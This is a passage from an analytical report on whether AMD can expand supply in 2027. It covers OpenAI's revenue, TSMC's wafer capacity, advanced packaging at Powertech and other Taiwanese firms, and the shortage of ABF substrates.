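This finding is weak evidence about sales in 2027. Managers find it hard to separate the effect of AI from other changes that year, and a company may spend heavily on a new tool for some time before its profits rise. Some of the gain also goes to customers as lower prices. The finding matters more for the years after 2027, when companies renewing large contracts will have had longer to judge whether the spending was worthwhile.

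### Earlier gluts in the chip industry

Chip shortages have often turned into gluts. When chips are scarce, prices rise and manufacturers expand, but their new factories open years later and at about the same time. Buyers make this worse by ordering more than they need, or by placing the same order with two suppliers and planning to cancel one. Orders in a shortage can therefore overstate demand, and the excess disappears once chips are easy to get.

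AMD itself has failed to foresee a sudden fall in demand. In August 2022 it forecast revenue of about $6.7 billion for the third quarter, but in October it reported about $5.6 billion because the pandemic boom in PC sales had ended. Memory makers suffered more. Samsung's chip division and SK Hynix both made heavy losses in 2023 and cut production.

Investors already fear a repeat. In late June 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, announced an 800 trillion won investment plan, and shares in memory companies swung on worries about oversupply, according to TechNews' *韓國砸 17 兆擴產嚇壞記憶體股？* (2026). The article adds that the plan faces many obstacles and that the shortage would be hard to relieve in the short term. Factories announced in mid-2026 could hardly cause a glut in 2027, but they could cause one by the end of the decade, when AMD may still be bound by contracts it signed to get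 through the shortage.

Unlike in 2022, AMD's largest customers plan their data centres with it, and a company that has a building and power waiting is less likely to have placed a duplicate order. But the orders are also far more concentrated, so a change of plan at OpenAI or Meta alone could cause a large shortfall in 2027, whereas the 2022 shortfall happened because millions of people lost interest in new PCs.

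### How AI revenue and usage grew in 2026

People and companies are paying a great deal for AI. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 1.7 times OpenAI's revenue, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). That puts OpenAI's revenue at about $10 billion, up about 50% from the previous quarter, and the two companies' total at about $27 billion. On 2 December, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users.

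These figures rule out the crudest version of the bubble argument, in which AI companies have little income except money from one another and from investors. They do not settle Awad's question of whether the companies' income is large enough for the amount being spent.

OpenAI's recent results make her question more pressing. Its annualised revenue, which extends a recent period's sales over a year, was about $50 billion at the end of November. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that this was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target. Its newest model, GPT-6.2, had sold poorly. The day the news spread, Nvidia's shares fell 8% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 12%, although Nvidia was also under pressure from a Senate hearing.

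OpenAI is also spending much more than it earns. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts its operating loss at $13.5 billion for the latest quarter. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it planned at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI has cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and has had difficulty raising even that.

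AMD's estimate of the value of its agreement with OpenAI implies that each gigawatt would cost OpenAI at least $17 billion, about a third of OpenAI's annualised revenue. That excludes the cost of buildings, electricity and other suppliers' chips.

However, OpenAI is not about to run out of money. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If OpenAI can spend all of it, that would cover about three years of losses at the expected rate. OpenAI says its advertising business is growing rapidly and that annualised revenue from its business customers doubled in the third quarter. The two flat months that followed a quarter of 50% growth could be a pause between successful models.

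A bad quarter for OpenAI does not prove that people want less AI, because some of its customers have gone to competitors, which also need accelerators. Demand for AI could keep rising while AMD's part of it falls short, depending on which competitors those customers choose. Anthropic buys AMD's accelerators, though its agreement is much smaller than OpenAI's. Google, whose newest model has also been gaining customers, relies largely on accelerators it designs itself.

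### Su's answer on a bubble

Reporters in Taipei asked Su on 6 October about apparent bottlenecks in developing some AI models and the suspicion that the industry was becoming a bubble. "I don't really believe that," she replied, according to the Central News Agency report in Newtalk's *科技領袖倡議放緩AI研發 蘇姿丰：創新與安全可並行* (2026). She added that AI was a very useful technology that could help solve all sorts of problems.

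She may well be right about that, but useful technologies can have bubbles too. Railways changed Britain permanently, but many people who bought railway shares in the 1840s lost their money. Her forecast the same day of "very, very high demand for the next several years", which AsiaOne reported, is more relevant. She sees her customers' plans in more detail than any outside analyst does, but she also has an obvious interest in sounding confident, and she spoke two months before the news of OpenAI's flat revenue.

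### The factual questions in dispute

The sceptics and AMD disagree on these points, most of which evidence from 2027 could settle:

- How many more advanced wafers can TSMC make for AMD in 2027 than in 2026?
- Will the packaging machines that AMD has paid for at smaller firms produce enough good parts in time?
- How much of AMD's memory for 2027 do its contracts guarantee, and at what price?
- Would suppliers have built the extra capacity without AMD's commitments, and sold it to Nvidia or someone else?
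- Can Helios racks go from first deliveries to gigawatts without serious faults?
- Can OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic pay for their deliveries on schedule, and how much of the money will come from customers rather than from lenders, investors and chip suppliers?
- Will use of AI grow faster than prices fall and chips improve?
- How much of what customers have ordered will they install and keep busy?

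## Advanced wafers and AMD's share of TSMC's output

A reporter in Taipei asked Su whether TSMC had discussed a possible investment in Texas with AMD. She did not answer directly, but said demand would stay very high for several years, "and so we need more advanced wafer capacity", according to AsiaOne. AMD depends on TSMC's most advanced production lines for its newest products, as do Apple, Nvidia and most other large chip designers. How many more wafers AMD gets in 2027 depends on how fast TSMC expands those lines and how it divides their output among customers.

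### Which process each product uses

A process, or node, is the whole recipe a foundry uses to make a chip. TSMC calls its 2-nanometre family N2 and its 3-nanometre family N3. Engineers design each die for one process and have to redo much of the work to move it to another, so spare N3 wafers cannot make up for a shortage of N2 wafers.

| TSMC process | AMD products that use it | Other large customers |
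|---|---|---|
| N2 | Computing dies of the MI455X; processor cores of Venice | Apple, Nvidia, Qualcomm, MediaTek |
| N3 | Supporting dies of the MI455X; computing dies of the MI350 series; some Turin CPUs | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek |
| 4-nanometre | Other Turin CPUs | Nvidia and many others |

N3 is especially crowded. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU (which Broadcom helps design), Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X were all moving to it in 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which described the shortage in March in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), estimates that AI accelerators could take 86% of N3 capacity by 2027.

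AMD has partly avoided the competition for N3 wafers by moving the main dies of the MI455X and Venice to N2. As these products replace the MI350 series and Turin, AMD will also need fewer N3 wafers for its older designs and can use some of the freed supply for the MI455X's supporting dies. But the MI455X still requires both processes, and an N2 shortage would now limit AMD's supply of both accelerators and server CPUs.

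### TSMC's spending and the shortage it expects

TSMC reported its third-quarter results on 15 October, nine days after Su spoke. Revenue was $46.7 billion, up 16% from the previous quarter. TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth to 44% but left its budget for factories and equipment unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The budget is $60 billion to $64 billion, a record.

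TSMC gave no capital spending budget for 2027. Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, according to Bloomberg figures that the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn published with a transcript of the call. Most of that spending will come too late to add wafers in 2027. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, according to The Decoder. That delay explains much of the present shortage.

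TSMC is building almost 20 factories, including packaging plants. C.C. Wei, its chairman and chief executive, told investors that yearly N2 capacity would more than double in 2027. TSMC normally stops expanding a process once it reaches its planned capacity, but it is building new N3 factories in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. It is also converting 5-nanometre lines to N3, which is much faster than building new factories. TSMC says its 7-, 5-, 3- and 2-nanometre lines have 85% to 90% of their equipment in common, according to I/O Fund's *TSMC's 3nm capacity might be the AI industry's true pain point* and a companion article.

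Even so, TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, as 박 (2026) reported in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. It expects demand to grow faster than its output. Machines for new production lines are also hard to get, though TSMC says it works with equipment makers well in advance.

Asian chip shares had been falling over fears that AI companies would slow their work or run out of money. TSMC responded that demand still exceeded what it could supply, even after allowing for cloud companies' finances and the supply of electricity. It had also sent staff to the United States to check on data-centre construction. TSMC has reason to reassure investors, but it would be left with idle factories if it overestimated demand, so its willingness to spend over $60 billion in a year makes its claim somewhat more credible. On 23 November, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported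 that TSMC's advanced lines still could not keep up with orders.

### How many wafers TSMC can make

TSMC does not publish monthly capacity for each process, so most available figures come from analysts and unnamed people in the supply chain. In August, TechNode reported that N2 capacity would reach 100,000 wafers a month (*TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers*, 2026). By late September, Taiwan's Economic Daily News expected 120,000 a month by the end of 2026, according to 董's *AI需求催化台积电加速扩产，2纳米月产能年底冲刺12万片*. TSMC was increasing N2 production at five factories at once, which it had never attempted with a new process.

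The later estimate makes Wei's promise for 2027 easier to believe. If N2 capacity rose evenly from 20,000 wafers a month at the start of 2026 to 120,000 at the end, it would average 70,000 for the year. To double that, TSMC would need to average 140,000 in 2027, only 17% more than its capacity at the end of 2026. The starting figure is a guess, but much of the doubling probably comes from a full year of production on lines that TSMC opened partway through 2026.

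TSMC's N3 capacity has less room to grow. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) puts it at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. The Economic Daily News expected nearly 180,000 in the fourth quarter and, on an optimistic view, 200,000 to 210,000 in 2027, which would be 11% to 17% more than in the fourth quarter.

JPMorgan thought N3 output was unlikely to pass 145,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to the hardware site Fudzilla. If TechNode's figures are right, TSMC had already passed that level by June. Converting production lines and improving productivity can evidently increase output faster than one would expect from counting new factories.

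### What AMD might get

Neither AMD nor TSMC publishes AMD's wafer allocation. 董 reports that AMD, Apple, Nvidia, Qualcomm and MediaTek had recently raised their N2 bookings by 10% to 20%, but TSMC does not comment on customers' orders. If all five are booking more, AMD's increase is weak evidence of a change in its share of TSMC's output.

In a more useful estimate, Morgan Stanley expects AMD to produce 6.75 million Venice CPUs in 2027, up from about 1.25 million in 2026 (Mujtaba, 2026, *AMD's EPYC Venice To Outpace NVIDIA's Vera CPUs*). The bank derived this from its forecasts of packaging capacity, so it is an indirect estimate of AMD's N2 needs. It also dates from June, before AMD raised its targets for server CPUs. Because Venice is replacing Turin, AMD's total server CPU output and wafer purchases need not rise fivefold along with Venice production.

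AMD's accelerator business is supposed to grow even faster than its server CPUs. I/O Fund, an investment research site, says AMD expects its data-centre GPU revenue to "significantly more than double" in 2027. TSMC expects its own revenue from AI accelerators to grow by somewhere between 55% and 60% a year from 2024 to 2029, and possibly faster, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*. Unless 2027 is well above that average, AMD will need a larger share of the wafers TSMC makes for accelerators. (The comparison is loose, because AMD's revenue also includes memory and other parts of the rack.)

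### From wafers to accelerators

AMD doesn't disclose its yields, so the figures in this example are invented.

Suppose an accelerator needs eight N2 dies of 150 square millimetres each. A wafer's area of about 70,700 square millimetres would fit 471 such dies, but about 50 are lost around the curved edge. If 80% of the remaining 420 work, the wafer yields 336 good dies, enough for 42 accelerators.

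The analyst's estimate of 3 gigawatts for 2027 equals 1.5 million accelerators at two kilowatts each. At 42 accelerators per wafer, they would need about 36,000 N2 wafers, or 3,000 a month. If the average Venice CPU uses four of the same dies, Morgan Stanley's figure of 6.75 million CPUs would require another 80,000 wafers, or 6,700 a month. Together, the accelerators and CPUs would use about 7% of the 140,000 wafers a month in the earlier example, and the CPUs would use more than twice as many as the accelerators.

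Real dies could easily be twice as large, which would roughly double AMD's needs. Even then, AMD would need only a modest part of TSMC's N2 output. Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar pattern across the industry. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies, but over 90% of its CoWoS packaging and HBM by value. Epoch concluded that packaging and memory were the main limits that year. SemiAnalysis's 86% is consistent with this because it is a forecast for N3 alone in 2027, after the accelerator makers have moved to it.

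Better yields would give AMD more chips without any new factory. If 90% of the dies worked instead of 80%, AMD would get 47 accelerators from each wafer instead of 42. Yields usually improve as a foundry gains experience with a process, and Wei described N2's yields as good.

Small dies also waste less silicon. If defects fall at random and any one of them ruins a die, making the die four times as large would cut an 80% yield to 41% (0.8⁴), because all four quarters must be free of defects. Chipmakers reduce this loss by including spare circuits and selling partly faulty dies as cheaper models, but the difference is still large, which is one reason AMD splits its processors into many pieces.

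### How TSMC divides scarce wafers

TSMC begins planning years before it makes a chip. It compares its customers' product plans with its own estimate of how many chips the world will need. It also talks to its customers' customers, such as the cloud companies that buy AMD's accelerators. These checks make it harder for a chip designer to get extra wafers by exaggerating its orders.

Price affects who gets TSMC's wafers, but the company does not simply sell to the highest bidder. TechNode reported in June that TSMC was planning to raise N3 prices by up to 15% in the second half of the year, yet the shortage continued. AMD could probably afford to pay more. Its estimate of the OpenAI deal implies revenue of about $34,000 per accelerator, assuming each uses two kilowatts. One wafer in the example would therefore support about $1.4 million of sales, far more than a phone maker earns from the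 same amount of silicon.

TSMC tends to give priority to large customers that commit early. In 2013 it spent $10 billion on capacity for Apple before it knew whether the investment would pay off, according to *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Apple spent $24 billion at TSMC in 2025, a fifth of the foundry's revenue. Wccftech's *TSMC's 3nm Chip Capacity Has Become So Constrained* says that long-standing customers such as Apple and Nvidia benefit most from the shortage of N3 capacity, and that AMD's and Intel's consumer chips get much less of that capacity than AI chips do.

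The shares can still change within a year. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple still dominated in September, but that Amazon had won more N3 capacity by sending TSMC additional AI chip designs. Wei said higher component prices were hurting the markets for phones and other consumer goods, and weak sales there may free more wafers. AMD can also move its own wafers from PC chips to server chips where both use the same process.

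AMD has some advantages in competing for TSMC's advanced wafers. It was the first company to bring a server processor to N2, so it has worked with TSMC on the process from early on. TSMC presumably also prefers not to depend too heavily on Nvidia. N2 output is set to double and AMD needs a fairly small part of it, so AMD will probably get substantially more N2 wafers in 2027. N3 is the greater worry, because its capacity is growing slowly and AMD has to compete for it with nearly every other accelerator designer.

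### Arizona, Texas and Samsung

Most of the extra wafers in 2027 will have to come from Taiwan. The table lists the main sources TSMC has described, along with Samsung.

| Source of wafers | Process | Start of volume production | Likely help to AMD in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 factories in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung | N2 | Already running | Large |
| Converted 5-nanometre lines in Taiwan | N3 | Already under way | Moderate |
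| New factory in Tainan | N3 | First half of 2027 | Some, late in the year |
| Second Arizona factory | N3 | Third quarter of 2027 | Very little |
| Another new factory in Tainan | N3 | First half of 2028 | None |
| Second factory in Japan | N3 | 2028 | None |
| Texas | Undecided | No date | None |
| Samsung | Undecided | No order announced | Almost certainly none |

TSMC's first Arizona factory already makes 4-nanometre chips, and AMD said in 2025 that it had validated Turin processors made there. The factory can therefore add to AMD's supply of older CPUs in 2027. TSMC has finished the building for its second Arizona factory and is installing machines. It has moved the start of production there slightly earlier, to the third quarter of 2027, but wafers take months to process and the dies then need packaging, so few could reach finished products before 2028.

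Neither factory meets AMD's need for N2. The Arizona capacity due in 2027 is for N3. Wei did say in October 2025 that TSMC was preparing to bring N2 to Arizona sooner than planned, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*.

Wei was more open about Texas than Su had been. He confirmed on the October call that TSMC was considering sites outside Arizona, including Texas, and that he had sent a team to assess the state. TSMC is also discussing using capacity at Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build, though Wei insisted that TSMC would have to operate any plant it used. Neither project has a firm plan or a production date. If Su was hinting at Texas in her answer about wafer capacity, the hint concerned the end of her three-to-five-year planning period, not 2027.

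Samsung is the only alternative that does not depend on TSMC. Chosun Biz, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *AMD seeks 'broader partnership' with Samsung*, reported that Samsung hopes to use its memory sales to AMD to win foundry orders. Samsung has some leverage because AMD badly needs its HBM. But AMD would have to redesign a die for Samsung's process, make test chips and check the yields, which usually takes well over a year. A supporting die would be a safer first order than an accelerator's computing dies because its performance matters less.

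Samsung could be useful to AMD without replacing TSMC. Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* roughly estimates demand for the most advanced wafers at 110% to 120% of capacity, which would leave about 9% to 17% of that demand unmet. Samsung or Intel could meet some of it. A credible second foundry might also help AMD negotiate better terms with TSMC, whose bargaining power over its customers is growing, according to *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026).

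## Packaging, substrates and storage from Taiwanese partners

More N2 wafers will raise AMD's supply only if packaging firms can keep up. AMD's newest products also need more advanced packaging than their predecessors. AMD has responded by paying Taiwanese companies to expand, including Powertech, which used to package mostly memory chips.

### How CoWoS, bridges and panels connect dies

In the original form of CoWoS, the dies sit on an interposer, a finely wired layer made of silicon because silicon can hold much finer wires than an ordinary substrate. TSMC makes interposers on wafers with chipmaking equipment, and a large accelerator needs a very large interposer.

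Little of that slab is necessary, because the densest wiring only has to cross the edges where two dies meet. A bridge is a small piece of silicon that sits under one of those edges. TSMC's newer CoWoS-L embeds several bridges in a base layer of cheaper material. AMD also uses this version, according to DIGITIMES's *AMD deepens Taiwan supply chain ties with US$10B-plus push* (2026).

AMD's own bridge method, elevated fan-out bridge (EFB), places the bridge on top of a standard substrate, whereas Intel's similar method sinks it into a cavity. Borecraft's *AMD scales bridge packaging to route around TSMC's CoWoS bottleneck* (2026) explains that packaging companies can assemble EFB on their existing lines. AMD therefore doesn't need TSMC's interposers for it. AMD already used EFB in 2021 to connect HBM to the processor dies of its MI200 accelerators.

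FOPLP assembles packages on rectangular panels instead of round wafers, with or without bridges. AMD is trying EFB on both surfaces, with ASE and its subsidiary SPIL building it on wafers and Powertech building it on panels.

If each package takes up a 70-millimetre square, a 300-millimetre wafer has room for nine, in a three-by-three grid. Powertech's panels measure 510 by 515 millimetres and would hold 49, in a seven-by-seven grid. The panel has 3.7 times the area of the wafer but would hold 5.4 times as many packages, because squares fill a rectangle better than a circle. TrendForce's *Powertech Bets NT$70B on World's First Panel-Level AI Chip Packaging in 2027* (2026) gives the actual number as 45 to 90 per panel, depending on package size.

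### Why AMD wants alternatives to CoWoS

People in the supply chain told DIGITIMES in May that CoWoS was still scarce and that AMD had limited access to it. Su gave a different reason at a briefing in Taipei that month, saying AMD was always looking for ways to reduce the cost of advanced packaging. Taipei Times (2026) reported that she did not think CoWoS would be a "big concern" because AMD's partners had built up capacity, although AMD had to plan ahead to get enough. AMD would invest in both methods and divide its products between them as demand developed.

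Su was unlikely to complain about TSMC while visiting Taiwan, so her answer doesn't rule out a shortage. But a cheaper packaging method is attractive even to a customer with plenty of CoWoS capacity.

Venice's design probably matters more than either reason. The dies in earlier EPYC CPUs communicated through ordinary substrate wiring and needed no advanced packaging. Venice uses EFB, so AMD has to find advanced packaging for millions of server CPUs a year as well as for its accelerators.

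### CoWoS capacity and AMD's share

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity. Epoch AI collected industry estimates for 2023 to 2025, and in June TrendForce (2026) relayed a forecast for 2026 from Taiwan's Economic Daily News. The figure for 2027 is a rumour from unnamed suppliers, reposted in July by AI Gossip (2026), an account on an investors' site.

| Year | TSMC's CoWoS capacity, wafers a month | Source |
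|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | 120,000 to 140,000 | TrendForce |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | AI Gossip |

Other packaging companies were adding 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. The Economic Daily News expected the gap between CoWoS demand and supply to shrink from about 20% in June to 10% by the end of the year, and further in 2027.

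Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* estimates that AMD will need about 530,000 CoWoS wafers in 2027, up from 130,000 in 2026, and that its share of total demand will rise from 9% to 20%. These figures imply that total demand will grow from about 1.4 million wafers to 2.65 million. AMD would account for about a third of that growth, and demand from other customers would still rise by about 60%.

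The reported capacity is roughly enough to meet the estimated demand. If TSMC goes from 130,000 wafers a month at the start of 2027 to 200,000 at the end, it will package about 2 million over the year, and other companies would add 660,000 at 55,000 a month. The total almost exactly matches the estimate, which is partly luck because the inputs are rough, but AMD could apparently quadruple its packaging without taking any capacity from Nvidia.

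More recent news suggests that the shortage is easing more slowly than the June forecast implied. In late October TSMC was reportedly planning to raise CoWoS prices by up to 20%, and packaging was taking longer because equipment was arriving late, according to SETN's *台積電CoWoS將漲價2成？* (2026). According to the July rumour, CoWoS machines take seven to nine months to be delivered. Epoch AI estimates that packaging happens about eight weeks before an AI chip ships, so a machine that TSMC orders after about March 2027 will add almost nothing to that year's shipments.

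Server CPUs probably account for most of the increase in AMD's packaging needs. At nine accelerators per wafer, as in the example above, the 1.5 million accelerators in the 3-gigawatt estimate would need about 167,000 wafers, less than a third of the 530,000. Most of the rest would be for Venice. Since AMD says Venice uses EFB, the 530,000 figure includes either bridge packages counted as CoWoS or some CPUs that TSMC is expected to package. Either way, each Venice CPU that ASE, SPIL or Powertech packages leaves more of AMD's CoWoS allocation for accelerators.

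### The $10 billion pledge

On 21 May 2026, AMD (2026) announced more than $10 billion of investments in Taiwan to expand partnerships and increase advanced packaging. It named these partners:

| Partners | What they do for AMD |
|---|---|
| ASE, SPIL | Develop and test EFB on wafers |
| Powertech | Makes EFB on panels |
| Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB, Kinsus | Supply substrates |
| Sanmina, Wiwynn, Wistron, Inventec | Build Helios systems |
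| AIC | Designs mechanical parts of the Helios rack |

AMD did not divide the sum among the companies or say over what period it would invest it. Su told reporters the next day that AMD was investing jointly with its partners so that capacity would be ready for sales from late 2026 through 2029. Taipei Times described this as securing packaging for the next three years.

News reports have described the $10 billion both as a promise and as money already spent. AMD's announcement supports the first description, because AMD listed its "future plans" for the investment among the statements that might turn out wrong. Focus Taiwan also wrote that AMD "will invest" the money. AMD's worldwide capital spending was about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2026, so it is very unlikely that the company had spent most of the $10 billion on machines by then. The total might also include advance payments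 and purchase orders, so outsiders can't work out how much is left.

AMD's pledged investment is large by the standards of the packaging business. In August, SPIL began building a CoWoS plant in the Taiwanese city of Douliu that will cost nearly NT$100 billion (about US$3.1 billion), according to TrendForce's *ASE's SPIL Breaks Ground on Nearly TWD 100B Plant in Douliu* (2026). AMD's pledge would pay for three such plants. But the Douliu plant won't start operating until 2028, so only the money AMD spends on machines for existing buildings will help in 2027.

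In October, Su said AMD would add to the sum (Focus Taiwan, *AMD to expand Taiwan supply chain investment as chip demand grows*, 2026). Because machines take most of a year to arrive, the additional money will mainly help AMD in 2028 and later.

### Powertech's panels

Powertech Technology (PTI), the world's largest contract packager of memory chips, has worked on advanced panel packaging since 2016. Its chairman, D.K. Tsai, said in late July 2026 that the company's fan-out panel-level packaging (FOPLP) project with AMD was on schedule and would enter mass production by mid-2027 (Han, 2026, *Powertech bets on AMD FOPLP mass production in 2027*).

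That date has held so far. In January, Powertech was aiming for the first half of 2027, according to Han and Kuo's *Powertech will invest NT$43.3 billion to accelerate FOPLP*. At the end of October, after the company's third-quarter results, Taiwanese analysts still expected production to begin in mid-2027, SETN reported in *明年EPS上看18元！「這封測大廠」搶搭超微FOPLP列車 目標價奔370元* (2026).

The AMD product is almost certainly Venice. Tsai said in AMD's May announcement that the panel work would support high-volume production of processors like Venice, and the machines AMD has placed at Powertech are also for Venice. The Economic Daily News reported that Powertech's mid-2027 production would be for AI chips with HBM, which Venice doesn't use. That description fits Broadcom, Powertech's other large panel customer, which designs custom AI chips for companies such as Google. AMD hasn't linked Powertech's panels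 to any particular Instinct accelerator, so they would ease the accelerator shortage only indirectly.

TrendForce reported that Powertech plans to expand from 1,000 panels a month in 2026 to 5,000 in 2028. TVBS, a Taiwanese broadcaster, reports a target of 6,000 for the company's main panel plant. AMD, Broadcom and other customers have booked all of Powertech's 2027 capacity, but neither Powertech nor AMD has disclosed AMD's share.

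A rough estimate suggests that Powertech won't contribute much in 2027. Suppose it processes 3,000 panels a month from July and AMD gets half of them. If CPUs ship about eight weeks after packaging, only the panels from July to October count towards the year's supply. At 45 to 90 packages per panel, AMD would get 270,000 to 540,000 CPUs even if every one worked, or 4% to 8% of the 6.75 million Venice CPUs that Morgan Stanley expects in 2027. The lower end is more likely because a new production line seldom reaches its planned output in the first month.

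In 2028, 5,000 panels a month would make 2.7 million to 5.4 million packages over the year, which would matter much more. Powertech has accordingly raised its planned investment from NT$43.3 billion in January to NT$70 billion (US$2.2 billion) in August. Broadcom is also setting up a US$400 million panel-packaging venture with Powertech in Singapore (Han, 2026, *Powertech and Broadcom expand AI ASIC push with US$400M Singapore FOPLP venture*). The venture should start production around 2028 and might leave more of the Taiwanese capacity for AMD.

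### Warping and yield

Warping and yield are the main technical problems with panels, according to SETN's *FOPLP封裝 法人看好這5檔* (2026). A package contains silicon, copper and resin, which shrink by different amounts as the panel cools, causing it to bend. The solder bumps between a die and a bridge are only a few hundredths of a millimetre across, so a slight bend can leave some of them unconnected.

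Size makes this much worse. For a gentle bend, the distance between the middle of a sheet and the line joining its ends is about L²/8R, where L is the sheet's length and R is the radius of the bend. Powertech's panel is 725 millimetres from corner to corner, while a wafer is 300 millimetres across. If both bend to the same radius, that distance is almost six times as large for the panel (725² ÷ 300² = 5.8). Packaging firms reduce the bending by holding panels flat on stiff carriers and choosing resins that shrink less, but they can't eliminate it.

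When packaging yield is low, AMD loses dies as well as packages, because the good dies in a faulty package usually can't be recovered. At a yield of 95%, AMD would lose the dies for five CPUs in every 100, and at 85% it would lose the dies for 15. Those dies come from the N2 wafers that everyone is competing for.

By May, Powertech's panel process had passed AMD's qualification tests. This is a milestone, because in July 2025 most industry experts still thought commercial use was further off than Powertech did (Taipei Times, 2025). But qualification shows only that Powertech can make good packages, and it could still have trouble making hundreds of thousands of them cheaply.

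TSMC is moving more cautiously. It plans pilot production of its own panel packaging in 2027 and mass production in the second half of 2028, according to I-Connect007. Its panels are 310 millimetres square, so they would warp only about twice as much as a wafer. Powertech will have a valuable lead if it succeeds with much larger panels a year earlier. Otherwise, AMD can fall back on ASE and SPIL, which make EFB on wafers and so avoid the panel problems.

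ASE expects to start mass production on an automated panel line of its own by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's *ASE Targets FOPLP Mass Production by End-2026* (2026). AMD hasn't announced any product for that line. AMD's packaging supply in 2027 will depend much more on TSMC's CoWoS expansion and on wafer-based EFB than on panels.

### The substrate shortage

AMD can get around the CoWoS shortage by using EFB, but all these packaging methods still need substrates. High-end substrates use a thin insulating film called Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), named after the Japanese food company that developed it.

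Borecraft reported in June that Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus, the three substrate makers AMD named in May, had sold all their ABF substrate capacity, with orders into 2028 and 2029. Wang's *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* (2026) forecasts that demand for high-end substrates will exceed supply in 2026 and that the gap will probably widen in 2027 and 2028. In April HSBC put the 2028 shortfall at 35%, as cited in 404K Semi-AI's *先进封装三足共振进入 2027 价差期* (2026). If that is a share of demand, about one order in three would go unfilled.

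The shortage can get worse even while every large supplier is expanding, because larger substrates with more layers can use up all the extra capacity. Unimicron's capacity could grow by 40% in 2026 alone, according to a March post by AI Gossip (2026).

Suppose a new chip needs a substrate 100 millimetres square with 20 layers, and the old one was 80 millimetres square with 16. The area grows by 56% and the number of layers by 25%, so each substrate takes almost twice as much work (1.56 × 1.25 = 1.95). A factory would have to nearly double its capacity to make the same number of substrates. With 40% more capacity, it would make 28% fewer. Larger substrates also have more places for a defect, which lowers the yield.

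Materials are another limit. Unimicron's chairman, S.C. Chien, said in September that the industry relied heavily on small and medium-sized Japanese suppliers for important tools and materials, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Equipment Demand Reportedly Jumps 90% in Just Over Half a Year* (2026). Small suppliers may be unable or unwilling to expand quickly to meet demand from chip companies such as AMD. AMD also can't quickly switch to new substrate makers, since testing and approving one takes years (t.media, 2026).

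### Why substrate makers spread their capacity

Substrate makers have good reason to be cautious after the last boom. Taipei Times (2022) reported that Unimicron's chief financial officer told analysts in February 2022 that its capacity was full until at least 2027. Demand fell after the pandemic, and Taiwanese substrate makers cut back their expansion. They were only emerging from those cutbacks in late 2025, according to Wang and Kuo's *Advanced packaging drives ABF substrate expansion*.

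Substrate makers now prefer to divide their capacity among several customers. AMD, Intel and Broadcom are all placing orders and are willing to share the risk of expansion, Wang reports, and substrate makers don't want idle factories if one customer's plans change. If a customer that takes 80% of a factory's output halves its orders, 40% of the factory stands idle, compared with about 13% if that customer takes only 25%. This approach would help much less if demand for AI fell generally, because all the customers would cut their orders together.

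This caution helps AMD because substrate makers have an interest in keeping it as a second large customer, even though Nvidia buys more and is paying some of them in advance to expand. The caution also slows the industry's growth, since companies that fear another glut build less than their customers ask for.

AMD said around the start of December that it had enough substrates for its 2027 forecast. That is plausible even in a worsening shortage, because AMD committed money to all three Taiwanese suppliers in May and the shortfall will first affect buyers who committed later. The greater danger is that a lack of substrates will keep AMD from exceeding the forecast.

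### Phison

Phison is a Taiwanese company that designs controllers for flash storage. Flash memory keeps data when the power is off, and solid-state drives use it in place of spinning disks. The controller is the chip in the drive that determines where to write data, corrects errors and spreads wear evenly across the flash.

There is very little evidence that Phison has a part in AMD's 2027 supply plans. DIGITIMES reported that Phison was among dozens of companies on the guest list for a dinner Su held with suppliers and customers in Taipei in May. AMD did not name it as a partner in the $10 billion investment, and neither company has announced an order or a joint product tied to the pledge. The two have worked together on PC storage. In 2019, Phison's controllers were in the first consumer drives to use PCIe 4.0, a faster connection that AMD's desktop platform introduced.

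A flash storage shortage could delay a finished Helios rack, but it wouldn't reduce the number of accelerators AMD can make, because drives aren't part of an accelerator's package. AI servers need a lot of flash storage to hold models and training data and to save the state of long jobs, but server builders and cloud companies can buy drives from many suppliers.

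## High-bandwidth memory for AMD's accelerators

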